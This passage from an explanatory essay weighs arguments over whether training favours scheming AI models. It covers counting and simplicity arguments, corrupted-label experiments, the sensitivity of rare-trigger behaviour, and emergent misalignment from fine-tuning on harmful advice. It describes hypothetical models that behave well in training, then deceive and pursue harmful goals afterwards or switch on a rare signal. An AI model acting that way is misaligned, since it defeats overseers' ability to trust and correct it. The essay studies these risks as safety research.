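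Belrose and Pope object to reasoning from the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable if nothing is known to favour one of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and they see no reason to trust any particular division for networks or goals. They also reject the simplicity argument and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

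In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that it should have counted programs instead of functions. Building on a point by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, he says that an argument from counting is then equivalent to an argument from simplicity. A short program leaves more memory free, and the free bits can take any value, so many more settings of the memory contain a short program than a long one.

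In the addition example, a table of the 992 training answers takes 992 × log₂ 19,999, or about 14,200 bits, while a program that adds might take 500. In a memory of 20,000 bits, the settings that contain the addition program outnumber those that contain the table by a factor of about 2¹³⁷⁰⁰. Counting settings therefore predicts generalisation. The prior over functions is similar, but it measures how many weight settings compute each function instead of assuming that memory works like a list of bits.

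Byrnes then applies the corrected count to goals. Specifying a goal such as helpfulness takes bits, while leaving the goal to chance takes none, and most random goals would be bad. He grants that this argument assumes a model already capable of long-term deception. He also accepts that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which counts against scheming if training favours fast programs, though he thinks this effect may be negligible.

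Researchers don't yet know whether real networks favour short programs. Belrose writes that she would be "shocked" if the simplicity they favour had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Her doubt is supported by the fact that networks struggle to learn parity, even though a short program can compute it.

The hazy version of the counting argument is harder to refute with examples of generalisation. Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Learning that Bob prefers Mexican food would make the count nearly irrelevant. But learning that he once ignored the numbers when choosing a film would tell you only that he has preferences, not what they are. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise shows that training strongly favours some outcomes, but someone still has to show that it disfavours schemers. The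 dispute continues, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out the argument's form again and applies it to superintelligent systems.

### What corrupted labels can add to the dispute

Researchers can use corrupted labels to measure how strongly training favours simplicity. Carlsmith suggests that a simpler algorithm might earn more reward by freeing up parameters, or that training might favour simplicity in addition to reward. In the second case, he notes, training can select a model that does worse on the training data, such as a network that follows the rule and doesn't learn the wrong labels. Modular addition networks did this, and their training accuracy was 35 points lower as a result, but only with weight decay or dropout. If that holds more widely, the strong preference for simplicity comes from something developers add to training and could adjust.

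The experiments can't show whether scheming is simple. With random wrong labels, a rule competes with a long list of exceptions, whereas an honest model and a schemer might give the same answers throughout training, so no label would count against either. Tests with coherent errors or unreliable cues are more relevant because they involve two competing rules. Another comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) with a video-game agent. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. However, a schemer would also collect the moved coin if it believed this would help it later.

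Belrose and Pope argue that networks prefer functions with low sensitivity, whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed. Transformers kept this preference when Peters and colleagues corrupted their inputs. But sensitivity is an average over all inputs, so a rare switch hardly affects it. The AND of 20 bits gives a different answer on only one string in about a million, and its sensitivity is 0.00004, compared with 1 for copying a single bit. By this measure, a model that misbehaves only in response to a very rare signal would count as simple.

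### Which choices tilt the bias

The UK AI Security Institute asks in *Learning Theory*, part of its Alignment Project research agenda, which "optimiser or architecture choices most strongly tilt inductive bias" towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. Inductive bias is whatever makes training prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well, and simplicity bias is one form of it.

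According to the agenda, this matters for safety because the bias determines what a model does on inputs unlike its training data. In the worst case, the model behaves well throughout training and pursues harmful goals afterwards. AISI argues that understanding and steering the bias is the most practical way to prevent this, since nobody can easily read a frontier model's goals from its weights.

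Developers would need different remedies depending on which account of simplicity bias is right. If the prior dominates, they would have to change the architecture, and a new optimiser would achieve little. If learning order dominates, the optimiser, learning rate and batch size become useful controls. If description length dominates, the amount and mix of data matter most, because they determine when a longer rule shortens the description of the data enough to offset its own length. AISI also asks whether a theory of training could predict if a run will recover after someone corrupts its data, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

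### General and narrow traits in fine-tuned models

In language models, training seems to produce a broad bad trait more readily than a narrow one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. When researchers fine-tune a chat model on harmful answers from one field, it often becomes harmful in others too, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the effect was first published hadn't expected it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those fields, respectively.

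To find out why the general trait wins, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medicine (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, 2025). When they mixed in good advice from other fields, the model either became generally misaligned or hardly learned the bad advice. They succeeded by penalizing the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's on questions outside medicine, as measured by KL divergence.

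| Training | Bad answers to medical questions (%) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60 | about 40 |
| Bad advice diluted 1:12 | under 5 | 0 |
| Bad advice with the KL penalty | up to 65 | 0 |

The team then compared the efficiency of the general and narrow solutions. Each solution was a small trained addition to layer 24 of the model's 48, with the original weights left unchanged. The addition was either a single vector added to the layer's activity or a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices that modifies the layer's weights, with a rank of 1 or 32. The team scaled each addition to different sizes and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size.

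To measure stability, they replaced the trained numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets how much of it they mix in. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased. Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. These models returned to the general solution.

These results are weaker evidence of simplicity bias than they seem, because the general solution also fitted the training data better. Any method that reduces the loss would favour it, which may be enough to explain why the models returned to it.

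The general model's better fit needs explaining, because a perfect narrow model would match it on every medical question. In the discussion below the post, the team suggests that the narrow model needs a filter to detect medical questions, and that the filter's mistakes add heavily to the loss. Suppose the general model always gives the recorded answer a probability of 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit. A narrow model that gives it 60% on 95 questions out of 100 and 0.1% on the other five does better on the 95 but averages 1.2 bits overall. A commenter objects that language models recognise medical questions easily, so the filter should rarely fail. The team hadn't tested the idea.

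The diluted data could provide a better test. Because it includes good advice from other fields, a model that was harmful only on medicine should fit it better than a generally misaligned one. General misalignment nevertheless appeared when bad medical advice made up just one sixth of the data. If the narrow solution has the lower loss on that mixture, training produced the broader trait despite its worse fit, which would be much stronger evidence of a bias. The post doesn't report those losses.

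It is also unclear in what sense the general trait is simple. The size of an addition to the weights is measured relative to the pretrained model, and harmfulness may be easy to add only because that model already represents it as a single concept. The bad advice is also a coherent error, since one trait accounts for all 6,000 examples. Another commenter notes that GPT-4o wrote the advice from a short instruction to be subtly harmful, so a model can reproduce much of the data by adopting that trait, while limiting it to medicine takes an extra condition. This fits the two-part code, but the experts' surprise shows how hard it is to predict which solution will be the short one for a given model.
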